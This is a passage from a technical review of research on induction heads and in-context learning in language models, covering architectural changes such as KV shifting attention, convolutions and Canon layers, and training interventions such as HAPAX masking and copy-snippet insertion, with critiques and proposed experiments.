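A change that makes induction possible in one layer doesn't always make it easier to learn. On the repeated passages, ordinary models reached 99% accuracy within 500 steps, while models with $\gamma$ of at least 0.5 leveled off between 88% and 94%. But the change helped in a 12-layer model with 91 million parameters, wider heads and a larger vocabulary. With $\gamma = 0.8$, induction emerged in all three runs after an average of 717 steps. Without the change, it emerged in two of three runs, after 2,700 steps. Whether the change helps or hurts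 can evidently depend on the setup, so smeared keys might not bring the phase change forward in models deeper than the two-layer one.

### Controls for models trained on text

Researchers could also run a control on ordinary text by smearing the queries of a one-layer language model and leaving its keys unchanged. Its heads would then have information about the token before the current one, which could help them recognize phrases, but they still couldn't find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. If the in-context learning score stayed low, the gain from smeared keys would be much harder to attribute to local information in general.

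Freezing $\sigma(\alpha)$ at 0.4 in one one-layer model and at 0.6 in another would give an even closer comparison. Both models would blend neighboring keys in nearly the same proportions, so both could match pairs of tokens. But in the ten-position example, a head at 0.4 can give B almost all its attention if the match is strong enough, while a head at 0.6 can never give it more than about 15%. If induction produces the gain, the model at 0.4 should show a jump and the model at 0.6 should show almost none.

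Researchers could also introduce smearing partway through training. Barez and colleagues group the smeared-key experiment with forked runs, in which researchers continue training from one snapshot in several ways, but Olsson and colleagues trained separate models. A real fork would be easy to set up because an ordinary one-layer model is the same as a smeared-key model with $\sigma(\alpha)$ at 1. Researchers could start from a late snapshot, set $\sigma(\alpha)$ just below 1 and let training adjust it. The score should begin to rise only once training lowers $\sigma(\alpha)$ in some heads and they start to match prefixes. Forks from several snapshots would show whether the score rises each time such heads form, whereas the two-layer pair provides only one shift in timing.

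Researchers could estimate how much of the gain comes through induction heads by deleting those heads from the trained one-layer model and comparing its score with the ordinary control's. Any remaining advantage would roughly measure how much the changed keys help in other ways. Repeating the comparison in models with four or six layers, with several runs of each, would test the claim about "larger" models.

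These experiments all make induction easier or undo that help, so none shows how an ordinary deep model would develop without induction heads. Showing this would require blocking induction while still letting layers compose, for example by preventing every head from attending to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token.

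## Later architectures that supply previous-token information directly

Several later designs also give layers direct access to the preceding token, and researchers have trained some of them with billions of parameters. Studies of these designs show that previous-token information makes matching and copying easier to learn, and some trace how models without ordinary attention match and copy. None repeated the smeared-key test at the billion-parameter scale. That would require training a modified model alongside an ordinary one, saving checkpoints of both often during the first few billion tokens, and checking whether induction heads and the in-context learning score rise earlier by the same amount.

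### KV shifting attention

Researchers at the AI company Baichuan designed KV shifting attention specifically to make induction easier. In *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, they describe heads that mix neighboring keys and, separately, neighboring values:

$$k_j^{\text{new}} = \alpha_1 k_j + \alpha_2 k_{j-1}, \qquad v_j^{\text{new}} = \beta_1 v_j + \beta_2 v_{j-1}$$

The numbers in each pair start between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, as in smeared keys, but training can then move all four to any value, including negative ones. If $\alpha_2$ and $\beta_1$ are 1 and the other two are 0, the position of B has the key for A and the value for B, which is what induction needs. With the opposite settings, a head that searches for A retrieves the token before A.

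This removes the need for a second layer and may also reduce the width a model needs. In the ordinary circuit, the residual stream at B's position has to hold both B and a copy of A. The paper proves that one KV shifting head of width $d$ can reproduce an idealized induction head exactly, whereas its construction for two ordinary layers uses width $2d$ and only approximates it. The proof shows only that these widths are sufficient, so an ordinary model may not need the extra width.

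The researchers tested the design on random sequences in which a repeated token always had the same successor. A one-layer ordinary transformer had difficulty learning the task. A one-layer KV shifting model learned it perfectly, and much faster than a two-layer ordinary model with twice as many parameters, although the paper shows the difference only as curves. Giving the ordinary model four layers didn't make it learn faster. When the researchers cut the width from 1,024 to 8, the two-layer ordinary model did very poorly, which is consistent with the argument about width.

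In another experiment, KV shifting neither helped nor hurt models in memorizing about 200 fixed three-token phrases. This is a useful control because smeared keys might also help heads recognize common phrases, but the experiment tested this only on a small task.

The researchers then trained pairs of language models on text, one pair with 2.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and the other with 19 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. KV shifting raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 36.5% to 38.6% in the smaller model and from 38.1% to 38.8% in the larger one. For the smaller pair, they also compared three ways of giving MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge:

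| Form of the test | Ordinary model | KV shifting | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No multiple-choice format, no examples | 30.4% | 32.2% | 1.8 |
| Multiple choice, no examples | 33.1% | 37.1% | 4.0 |
| Multiple choice, five examples | 37.3% | 40.9% | 3.6 |

Examples added 3.8 points to the KV shifting model's accuracy and 4.1 to the ordinary model's. If easier induction mainly helped a model learn from examples, they should have added more to the KV shifting model's accuracy. Using context may still help with multiple-choice questions without examples, since the model can compare the options in the prompt. That could explain why the gain from KV shifting is smallest without the multiple-choice format.

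These results come too late in training to be evidence about the phase change. The earliest benchmark scores for the smaller pair were measured after 340 billion tokens of training. Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that an ordinary model with the same batch and context size forms induction heads at about 2.5 billion tokens.

KV shifting may also help for reasons unrelated to induction. At a very high learning rate, training failed for all five ordinary models with 1.5 billion parameters but for none of the matching KV shifting models. The researchers suggest that smoother training partly explains the lower loss of their 2.9-billion-parameter model, which they trained at a high learning rate.

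This model also learned mixing numbers that suit induction less than one might expect. It has 128 sets of keys and values, each with its own four mixing numbers. With the random starting values, about a quarter of the sets, or 32, had the arrangement that suits induction, with keys mostly from the previous token and values mostly from the current one. After training, only 17 did. In 102 sets, keys and values came mostly from the same token, as in an ordinary head. Seventeen sets could be enough, since induction heads are a small minority in ordinary models too, but the study didn't check whether these heads match prefixes.

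### Short convolutions in attention and state-space models

A short convolution replaces each position's vector with a weighted sum of that vector and the few before it. It is a standard part of many state-space models, which process text one token at a time and compress it into a fixed-size state instead of attending to every earlier token. In Mamba, a widely used state-space model, each block combines a short convolution with the recurrent part that updates the state, as *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) describes.

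Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, tested how adding a convolution affects recall in attention models. The models were given a list of paired tokens, such as "A 6 I 9 C 7", and then had to give the partners of several queried tokens. A one-layer attention model got 2% right, and adding a convolution before the queries, keys and values raised this to 99%.

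Applying the convolution only to the keys worked equally well, which fits the smeared-key result. Applying it only to the values also worked equally well, which is harder to explain because the key at the position of "6" still contains no information about "A", so a search for "A" shouldn't find it.

Okpekpe and Orvieto also followed one-layer models through training. The plain attention model's loss dropped suddenly but its accuracy hardly changed, so a sudden drop in the loss can occur without successful recall. They suggest that the model was trying to form induction heads, although they didn't examine its attention patterns. Hyena, an architecture based on long convolutions, improved smoothly until its recall was perfect, which shows that matching and copying can develop without a phase change.

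Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, tested where two-layer models link a token to its partner. They changed the relevant token in the list, for example turning "C 3" into "D 3", which made the model fail when asked about C. They then copied the internal vector at one position from the original run into the altered run. If this restored the right answer, the link must have passed through that position.

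In the attention model, restoring the vector at the partner's position between the two layers raised the probability of the right answer from about 5% to 100%, as we'd expect from the usual two-head circuit. In Mamba, the same change had almost no effect, but restoring the vector at the final query returned the probability to its original 90%. Evidently, a single Mamba layer both made the link and retrieved the answer.

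Arora and colleagues found that in nine of the ten Mamba models that learned the task, the first layer's short convolution carried information about a pair's first token to the start of the next pair, one step further than in the attention model. In "C 3 F 9", for example, information about C reached the position of F. The recurrent part of the layer then retrieved the answer from there. Arora and colleagues still call this induction because the model first links the two tokens and then looks up the link.

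Mamba couldn't learn the recall task when its convolution covered only the current token, but it could when the convolution also covered the previous one. This resembles the smeared-key test, since previous-token information and recall appear together. But the task tests only recall, so the result doesn't show how much recall contributes to in-context learning on ordinary text.

Okpekpe and Orvieto, however, found that removing the convolution from a one-layer Mamba lowered its accuracy only from 99% to 98%. Their models had more to learn from, because each sequence had several graded queries, while Arora and colleagues' had one. They also found that Mamba learns recall only within a narrow range of learning rates, which a coarser search could miss. Either difference might explain the conflicting results, but neither study tested this.

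In another task from Arora and colleagues, the linked tokens were not always adjacent, so a fixed connection to the previous token was less useful. Mamba without its convolution learned this task using two layers, much as attention does. A model prevented from matching and copying in one way may therefore learn to do so in another.

### Canon layers

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, turned the short convolution into a component for any architecture, called a Canon layer. It adds a weighted mix of the current vector and the three before it:

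$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{k=0}^{3} w_k \odot h_{t-k}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each coordinate has its own weight. The full version applies this operation at four places in every layer: before the attention heads; to their queries, keys and values; before the MLP; and inside the MLP. Canon layers therefore affect much more than induction. If they made induction heads and in-context learning appear earlier together, that would be weaker evidence that the heads were responsible than the same result with smeared keys, which change only the heads' attention patterns.

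A one-layer transformer needed a width of at least 128 to pass a test of copying 500 tokens. With Canon layers, it succeeded at a width of 16, as did an ordinary two-layer model. This fits Sanford and colleagues' proof, which allows a single layer to perform induction if the model is large enough for the length of the text.

In language models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the benefit of Canon layers was generally smaller than the variation between random starting points. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Canon layers then improved the benchmark average in all eight matched pairs of transformers. At 8 billion parameters, the model with Canon layers reached the ordinary model's final MMLU accuracy with about 28% fewer tokens.

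Allen-Zhu also tested recall by placing five people's birth years among unrelated text and asking for one of them. With 500 tokens of unrelated text, transformers with and without Canon layers were at least 99.5% accurate. With 4,000 tokens, Canon layers raised accuracy from 39.8% to 93.1% in the models with 1.3 billion parameters. But the models with Canon layers also used a reduced form of position encoding, and 4,000 tokens is close to the longest text they were trained on, so the change in position encoding could account for some of the gain.

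Two open models, Inkling with 975 billion parameters and Marin with 535 billion, also use short convolutions. Marin applies one to its keys and Inkling to its keys and values, so both use a mechanism related to smeared keys at a far larger scale than the original experiment. To learn about induction heads from these models, researchers would need snapshots from early in training and comparable models without the convolutions.

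### Built-in n-gram heads

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, directly supplied the match between recent and earlier tokens, instead of the previous-token information needed to find it. They first studied how ordinary transformers learn an artificial language from examples. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings produced by the same randomly generated set of rules, and the model had to continue them correctly. In an eight-layer transformer with one head per layer, two early heads attended to the previous token. A later head attended to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the last two tokens. The researchers call this an n-gram head, a version of an induction head that can match more than one token.

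They then built such heads into other models. Write $x_i$ for the current token. A built-in head divides its attention equally among all earlier positions $j$ for which

$$x_{j-k} = x_{i-k+1} \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, n,$$

so the $n$ tokens before position $j$ are the same as the last $n$ tokens of the text. Training can't change this attention pattern and only determines how the model uses what the head retrieves. With $n = 1$, the pattern is that of an ideal induction head.

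The researchers added these heads to RetNet and GLA, two models that compress earlier text into a fixed-size state. The table shows how often the language's rules allowed each model's next symbol.

| Model | No built-in heads | $n = 1$ | $n = 1, 2$ | $n = 1, 2, 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 80.0% | 81.4% | 92.5% | 94.0% |
| GLA | 52.6% | 81.9% | 92.9% | 94.6% |

An ordinary transformer scored 92.6%. Two-token matching alone brought both recurrent models to about that level, so poor matching caused much of their disadvantage.

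The heads also helped on ordinary text, in models with 340 million parameters trained on 7 billion tokens. The ordinary transformer gained most, even though it can form induction heads without them. Its perplexity fell from 16.96 to 15.82, which means its average loss fell by about 0.07 nats. In GLA, heads that matched one, two and three tokens reduced the loss by about 0.027 nats, compared with 0.007 for heads that matched only one, so the simplest induction rule, single-token matching, accounted for only a small part of the benefit. Akyürek and colleagues reported the average loss over all positions, so we can't tell whether the gain was larger at token 500 than at token 50.

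This design could be used to test how induction heads affect the timing of in-context learning during training. When Singh and colleagues supplied the correct attention pattern in their synthetic task, the model learned to copy smoothly, without a plateau. If induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning on text, a model with built-in heads should make much of that gain early and without a sudden jump. Akyürek and colleagues reported only final results, so this prediction remains untested.

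### What the studies measured

| Design and study | Induction heads or an equivalent | In-context learning score or few-shot accuracy | Followed through training |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV shifting attention | Accuracy on repeated random tokens, but no check for induction heads in the language models | Five-shot MMLU accuracy | Induction in small models throughout; language-model benchmarks only at three late points |
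| Short convolutions, Okpekpe and Orvieto | Recall accuracy, but not the mechanism | Neither | Loss and recall accuracy |
| Short convolutions, Arora and colleagues | Yes, by restoring internal vectors | Neither | Main results are for trained models |
| Canon layers | Recall accuracy, but not the mechanism | No in-context learning score; benchmarks and recall from the prompt instead | Loss, benchmarks and synthetic recall, but not heads |
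| Built-in n-gram heads | Yes, from attention patterns in a transformer trained on artificial languages | Neither; accuracy on new artificial languages instead | No |

KV shifting attention comes closest to a larger version of the smeared-key test, because its paper measured both induction and few-shot accuracy, though in different models. The language models' lower losses show that the design helps prediction, but this could happen without any change in when induction heads form or how much they contribute.

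### The function and the head that performs it

Mamba has no ordinary attention heads, so only the copying part of Olsson and colleagues' definition of an induction head applies to it directly. However, it can use a convolution and a recurrent state to find a match and retrieve what followed. The evidence from Mamba therefore supports the importance of matching and copying more than that of any particular kind of head.

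*Transformers are SSMs* (2024), which introduced Mamba-2, reports that the original Mamba paper included a synthetic task called "Induction Heads". Despite the name, passing this task doesn't show that a model has induction heads, because a model passes by giving the right token, whatever mechanism it uses.

The mechanism still affects how well the function works. An attention head can look back at every earlier token, but a recurrent model must store what it needs in a fixed-size state. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* finds that both this state and the vectors representing tokens must grow as the vocabulary grows. In Allen-Zhu's birth-year test, with 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the best recurrent model with 8 billion parameters got 68.2% right, while both transformers of that size got over 97%.

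Recurrent models still predict ordinary text about as well as transformers. With Canon layers, the 8-billion-parameter GLA5, an improved version of GLA, had a perplexity of 9.22 on Wikipedia articles, compared with 9.19 for the transformer. This is some evidence against the strong claim, if that claim means that in-context learning depends mostly on precise recall over long distances. But repeated names in an article are probably easier to recall than one of five similar birth years. Recurrent models also stored more facts in their weights in Allen-Zhu's synthetic tests, which could offset weaker use of context. Comparing the two models' losses at tokens 50 and 500 would help separate these effects.

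## Changing the training data or loss to promote or suppress copying

Researchers can also leave the architecture alone and change how much a model gains from copying during training. This brings them closer to an experiment that smeared keys couldn't provide, where layers can compose but induction heads don't form. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, by Kerem Şahin and colleagues, comes closest. The team suppressed copying in models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, then checked whether the models still learned abstractive tasks, such as naming capitals.

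### Leaving repeated pairs out of the loss

Blocking the heads directly was difficult. The researchers first penalized attention to the token after an earlier copy of the current one. When they computed the penalty on random sequences, the model still attended this way on natural text. When they computed it on the training text, prefix-matching scores fell, but the model still copied by attending one position later, presumably because an earlier head had moved the information there.

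They also reset the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score passed 0.3. A model with 160 million parameters then formed about three times as many induction heads as usual. So forbidding the usual attention pattern, the control suggested for smeared keys, might not prevent induction.

The method they settled on changes what the model gains from copying. They called it HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. HAPAX leaves the token at position $t$ out of the loss if it completes a pair that appeared earlier in the same context, that is, if

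$$(x_{t-1}, x_t) = (x_{i-1}, x_i) \quad \text{for some } i < t.$$

When "The Dursleys" appears a second time, the loss leaves out "D", "urs" and "leys", because each follows the same token as it did the first time. These tokens stay in the input, so the model can still use them to predict later ones. A token that recurs after a different token still counts toward the loss.

The researchers trained an ordinary and a HAPAX version of a 1-billion-parameter model on the same 41.7 billion tokens, of which HAPAX left out 13.2 billion (31.7%). To check that any harm to the model didn't come simply from having less to learn from, they trained a third version for 5,000 steps, leaving out the same number of tokens from each context at random. They tested copying on sequences of 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, where the model had to supply the 25th.

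| Training, at step 5,000 | Accuracy on random repeats | Validation loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random masking | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

Random masking barely affected copying, so the amount of missing text can't explain the HAPAX result. The suppression weakened somewhat later in training, with the HAPAX model's accuracy going from 86% below the ordinary model's at step 5,000 to 66% below it at the end. The HAPAX model also did worse on few-shot tasks that require copying from the prompt. For example, it picked the first of three listed items 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model.

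In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, in a sudden early spike followed by a decline. Only one head in the HAPAX model reached that score, and prefix matching developed gradually, over about 1,800 steps. Of the HAPAX model's ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six suppressed copying by making the repeated token less likely, so they are not induction heads by Olsson and colleagues' definition. Two of the ordinary model's top ten heads also made the repeated token less likely.

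### Why the mask teaches a model to avoid copying

HAPAX drops a position from the loss when the actual next token repeats an earlier continuation. This removes practice at copying, but it also means that the earlier continuation is wrong at every position that remains.

The effect on an ideal model is easy to work out. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability that token $x$ comes next in a given context, and let $w(x)$ be the weight that the loss gives to the position when $x$ does come next. The expected loss is $-\sum_x w(x)\,p(x)\ln q(x)$, and the model's probabilities $q(x)$ minimize it when

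$$q(x) = \frac{w(x)\,p(x)}{\sum_y w(y)\,p(y)}.$$

Random masking gives every possible next token the same average loss weight, so the best prediction is still the true probability. HAPAX instead sets the weight to 0 for any token that has already followed the current one and 1 for all others, so the best prediction gives those repeated continuations a probability of zero.

At the first "Mrs Potter" in the Harry Potter passage, copying would predict "D". Suppose the true chances are 60% for "D", 5% for "Potter" and 35% for other tokens that haven't followed "Mrs" yet. A model that can't copy would give "D" a probability based on its general knowledge. An ideal HAPAX model gives "D" no probability and raises "Potter" to $0.05/0.40 = 12.5\%$. Training thus rewards the model for finding the token that an induction head would copy and then ruling it out.

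*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports that when the researchers repeated passages of natural text, the HAPAX model's accuracy on the repeated part fell as training continued. They attribute the drop to a growing incentive not to repeat.

The validation losses suggest how large the combined effect is. At step 5,000, the HAPAX model's loss was 1.09 nats higher. If the two models predicted the tokens that HAPAX keeps about equally well, and the validation text repeats itself as much as the training text, the whole difference comes from 31.7% of the tokens:

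$$\frac{1.09}{0.317} \approx 3.4 \text{ nats per repeated token}.$$

The ordinary model would then give these tokens about 31 times as much probability, on a geometric average. Some of that gap comes from copying that the HAPAX model never learned and some from active avoidance, but the losses alone don't show how much comes from each.

A more neutral mask would drop a position whenever the *current* token has appeared before, whether or not the next token repeats its earlier continuation. This mask would depend only on the context, so training would neither reward nor punish copying, but the model would lose most of its training on what follows common words such as "the".

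### Abstractive tasks without strong induction heads

The researchers tested both models on 34 abstractive tasks, with five examples in each prompt. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples and a model can score well by copying it. They therefore also ran every task with the right answer excluded from the examples.

| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
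|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing or counting letters (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying or answering longer texts (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

In the standard version, 22 tasks showed a statistically significant difference, 13 favoring HAPAX and 9 favoring ordinary training. With the answer kept out, 28 tasks showed a significant difference, and 26 of them favored HAPAX.

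The second comparison takes an advantage away from the ordinary model by keeping the answer out of the prompt, but it also gives an advantage to a model that has learned to avoid earlier continuations, because every answer shown in the prompt is wrong. In the sentiment task, the answer is either "positive" or "negative", so if the right answer is "positive", all five examples must say "negative". The ordinary model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7% in this version, while the HAPAX model's rose from 17.4% to 36.8%. In the 2.8-billion-parameter HAPAX model, it rose from 28.8% to 86.7%. Seeing only examples of the wrong answer shouldn't teach a model more about sentiment, so much of this gain probably comes from ruling out the answer it has just seen.

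Tasks with many possible answers are better evidence, because keeping the right answer out of the prompt hardly changes them. In the standard version, the HAPAX model named 42.3% of capitals correctly, compared with 29.6% for the ordinary model, and formed 78.2% of past tenses correctly, compared with 55.3%. Avoiding repetition can't by itself produce the name of a capital that isn't in the prompt, but it might explain why HAPAX did better, because the ordinary model may sometimes have copied an answer from an earlier example. The ordinary model did soon begin to repeat itself when it continued short passages of text, and an AI judge rated 84% of its continuations as not fluent.

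The HAPAX model seems to have learned these tasks about as well as the ordinary one. Both models did better on most tasks with five examples than with one, so they were using the examples and not only what they remembered from training. However, neither was strong overall. Accuracy on Japanese translation, for instance, was 0.4% and 2.3%, and scores this low are weak evidence about how the ability develops.

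HAPAX didn't delay these abilities either. With the answer kept out, the two models' accuracy began to rise at similar points in training. In two further pairs of runs, accuracy stayed below 3% until step 3,000 in both kinds of model. The ordinary models' in-context learning score had already peaked at step 1,600, roughly 3 billion tokens earlier at about 2.1 million tokens per step. Ordinary models therefore began to improve on the abstractive tasks well after their phase change, and models without a phase change began to improve at about the same step as the ordinary ones.

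### The in-context learning score with and without copyable tokens

In the two further ordinary runs, the in-context learning score rose to 0.45 nats and then settled at 0.42, much as in Olsson and colleagues' models. But in the HAPAX runs it stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then fell steadily below zero, so the models predicted token 500 worse than token 50.

A negative score might suggest that the HAPAX model can't use context, but avoidance alone could produce it. Repeated pairs are more common late in a text. Write $f_{50}$ and $f_{500}$ for the shares of tokens at the two positions that complete an earlier pair. If copying lowers the loss on such tokens by $g$ nats on average, it adds

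$$(f_{500} - f_{50})\,g$$

to the score. Suppose, for illustration, that the shares are 10% and 25%. A model that gains 2 nats on each of these tokens by copying adds 0.3 nats to its score. A model that loses 2 nats on each of them by avoiding copying subtracts 0.3. The two scores then differ by 0.6 nats, even if the models use context equally well everywhere else.

The gap between the ordinary and HAPAX scores therefore exaggerates how much copying contributes to the ordinary score. In the further runs, the gap is larger than the ordinary model's entire score, so it can't measure the share of in-context learning that comes from copying.

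A second measurement of the score avoids this problem by using only samples in which copying could predict neither token 50 nor token 500. On these samples, the ordinary model's score no longer jumped. The HAPAX model's score was somewhat higher, though not significantly so, and its losses at both positions were lower.

The jump that Olsson and colleagues used to date the arrival of in-context learning disappears when the score excludes tokens that an induction head could copy. This is the most persuasive evidence in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* that copyable tokens dominate the score. It comes from an ordinary model trained with an ordinary loss, so it doesn't depend on anything unusual a model learns from HAPAX.

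"Copyable" has a narrow meaning here, though, because the filter excludes only tokens that complete an exact earlier pair. If "Dursley" has followed "Mr" but not yet "Mrs", the "D" in the first "Mrs Dursley" still counts as a token that copying can't predict, even though a looser form of induction could predict it. The result rules out a large, sudden gain on tokens that literal copying can't predict. These tokens may still gain something from context, and heads that match prefixes more loosely may contribute to that gain.

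### Why some prefix matching survives

Prefix matching became weaker under HAPAX but didn't disappear, which is puzzling if the loss no longer rewards copying. The researchers suspected that previous-token heads were partly responsible. These heads have other uses, such as putting together words that the tokenizer has split, so a model should learn them anyway. Later heads might then match prefixes to some extent because information about the previous token is available.

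To test this, they copied the output of layer 4, the earliest layer with a strong previous-token head, from an ordinary model at step 5,000 into the same model with its random starting weights. No layer up to that point contained a strong prefix-matching head, and all later layers were untrained. The highest prefix-matching score in the untrained layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three highest-scoring heads were also among the top five at the end of ordinary training. The HAPAX model had the same starting weights, and the scores of two of its top three heads also rose in this test.

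So a few heads lean slightly toward prefix matching before any training, and previous-token information is enough to bring this out. But a score of 0.122 is far below 0.8, which one HAPAX head exceeded. Avoidance is a plausible explanation for the stronger heads, because a model has to find an earlier continuation before it can rule it out, and prefix matching finds it. This would also explain the six heads that match prefixes and then make the matched token less likely.

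HAPAX is therefore a good test of what happens without strong copying, but a weaker test of what happens without prefix matching. The HAPAX model did seem to depend less on previous-token heads, which form the first half of the induction circuit. Removing the two strongest reduced the ordinary model's few-shot accuracy almost to zero, while the same kind of removal did less damage in the HAPAX model. Function-vector heads, which encode a few-shot task, still formed and mattered in the HAPAX model.

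### A stricter mask, a larger model and other seeds

Exact matching leaves some repetition in the loss. For example, "National" with and without a leading space are different tokens, but their embeddings, the vectors that represent them at the model's input, are very similar. The team trained a stricter version that drops a position from the loss if both tokens of the pair are similar to those of an earlier pair, with a cosine similarity above 0.3. This removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss, and the resulting model's accuracy on random repeats was 89% below the ordinary model's.

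The stricter model also did worse on abstractive tasks. It averaged 10.9% in the standard version and 12.8% with the answer kept out, while the ordinary model averaged 20.6% and 15.1%. Its accuracy was about the same as the ordinary model's on capitals (29.1% against 29.6%) and higher on translation (7.9% against 4.3%), but lower on past tenses (38.9% against 55.3%). Past and present forms of a verb often have similar embeddings, so the mask may have removed the text from which the model learns such relations. There is no control that masked 52.5% of tokens at random, so we can't tell how much of the decline comes from less copying and how much from less training.

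At 2.8 billion parameters, the team compared only ordinary training and the original mask, on 52.4 billion tokens. The pattern was similar. HAPAX scored 25.2% on the standard tasks and 30.3% with the answer kept out, while the ordinary model scored 23.0% and 18.4%. HAPAX was again much worse on random repetition and the overall in-context learning score.

The main results come from one training run of each kind. The two further pairs of 1-billion-parameter runs started from different random seeds, but they also used different hardware and a different number format, and stopped at 18,000 steps. In those pairs, the ordinary models had 8 and 9 heads with a prefix-matching score above 0.8, while the HAPAX models had 1 and 2. Chance is unlikely to explain a central contrast this large, but small differences on individual tasks could easily change from run to run.

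### Weighting repeated tokens up or down

HAPAX either includes a token in the loss or leaves it out. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) both raised and lowered the weight, using the same two-layer, attention-only architecture with 3 million parameters that Hoogland and colleagues had tracked during training.

They chose the tokens using a trained model rather than by looking for repeated pairs. As in *Embryology of a Language Model*, they gave every token one number per attention head, called a susceptibility, which indicates whether the head helps to predict that token. Tokens that repeat an earlier pair had strongly negative values along the second principal component of these numbers. The researchers then trained new models in which strongly negative tokens had a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 and tokens with positive values kept a weight of 1, with four models for each setting.

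With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed sooner and reached higher prefix-matching scores. Models with ordinary weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. This looks different from Aoyama and colleagues' finding that more repetition in the training text made prefix matching rise faster but not detectably sooner. But some of the acceleration in Wang and Murfet's models may also be a steeper rise rather than an earlier start.

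Wang and Murfet didn't test whether in-context learning changed along with the induction heads, and they reported neither the in-context learning score nor few-shot accuracy. They did compare the loss on ordinary text for one model of each kind. The loss curves separated around the time induction heads would normally form, except that the curve for the model with a weight of 4 separated sooner. We would expect this if copying accounts for part of the drop in loss at that point. But this loss is averaged over all positions, so it can't substitute for the in-context learning score.

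The model with ordinary weights ended with the lowest loss, so earlier and stronger induction heads did not make for better predictions overall. The formula for the best prediction under a weighted loss explains why. Suppose an earlier continuation is right half the time. If the loss gives it a weight of 4, the best prediction for it rises from 50% to

$$\frac{4 \times 0.5}{4 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5} = 80\%.$$

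On ordinary text, where copying is still right only half the time, the average loss for this choice rises from 0.69 to 0.92 nats. The extra weight therefore trains the model to copy too confidently, and a weight of 0 trains it not to copy at all.

Changing the weights also affected more than induction heads. Previous-token heads became weaker or stronger with the weighting, and removing the weight altered how the model responded to parts of words, numbers and opening brackets. These 16 models would still be useful for the missing test, in which researchers could measure losses at tokens 50 and 500 throughout training to see whether the score rises sooner as the weight increases. Returning to ordinary weights once the heads had formed would let the model unlearn its overconfidence and make the comparison cleaner.

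With the current method, estimating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. To save time, the researchers estimated them for only about 4,000 steps' worth of text and reused that text for up to 20,000 steps.

### Adding text that can only be copied

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, left the loss unchanged and added text that rewards copying. Their method, Bi-Induct, inserts short snippets between ordinary training texts. Each snippet contains 20 random tokens, a space, and then the same 20 tokens again, in the original order in one version of the method and in reverse in another. A third version mixes the two. At the start of training, a snippet preceded each ordinary text with 50% probability, and this probability decreased steadily during training.

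The researchers trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and averaged the main results over three runs. They kept the total amount of computation the same with and without snippets, so the snippets replaced some ordinary text. They acknowledge that this replacement could explain part of their results.

When Sabry and Belz describe induction activity as emerging "earlier", they mean in a layer closer to the input. With snippets, the strongest induction heads were about three layers earlier in the 0.13-billion-parameter model and about two layers earlier in the 0.5-billion one. Sabry and Belz examined the heads only at the end of training, so their results don't show how soon the heads formed and aren't evidence about the timing of the phase change.

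The snippets also didn't increase induction activity at every size. The researchers took the highest-scoring head in each layer and counted how many of these had a positive induction score. At 0.13 billion parameters, the best snippet version had 5 such heads, compared with 3 for ordinary training. At 0.5 billion, it had 8 compared with 7. At 1 billion, ordinary training had more, with 12 compared with 6, and its induction heads were also in earlier layers. The paper's general claim that Bi-Induct reliably increases induction activity therefore doesn't fit its largest model. Reversed snippets didn't produce backward-copying heads at any size.

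The researchers measured few-shot accuracy on 14 standard benchmarks, using three examples, and on 19 short tasks, using ten. Ten of the short tasks ask the model to pick an item from a list in the prompt. The others include changing a word's capitalization and counting its letters. The table compares ordinary training with the version that used only forward copying. Its last column gives the relative change in accuracy on the short tasks when the researchers switched off the head with the highest induction score in each layer.

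| Model and training | Benchmarks | Short tasks | Perplexity | Change without top induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B, ordinary | 22.7% | 5.3% | 21.8 | −22.6% |
| 0.13B, snippets | 21.9% | 4.1% | 25.8 | −4.9% |
| 0.5B, ordinary | 23.6% | 9.6% | 16.0 | −14.6% |
| 0.5B, snippets | 23.9% | 7.8% | 17.9 | −10.3% |
| 1B, ordinary | 24.2% | 20.0% | 14.1 | −19.5% |
| 1B, snippets | 23.9% | 15.2% | 14.9 | −14.5% |

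The benchmarks hardly changed. On the short tasks, the mixed snippets gave a small advantage at 0.5 billion parameters (10.4% against 9.6%), but at 1 billion every snippet version scored about five points below ordinary training. Even the score for picking the first of three items, which is close to pure copying, fell from 69.4% to 52.4% with forward snippets. Copying random tokens may be poor training for these tasks because the repeat in a snippet is always exact, so the model never has to judge whether to copy, which it must do in ordinary text.

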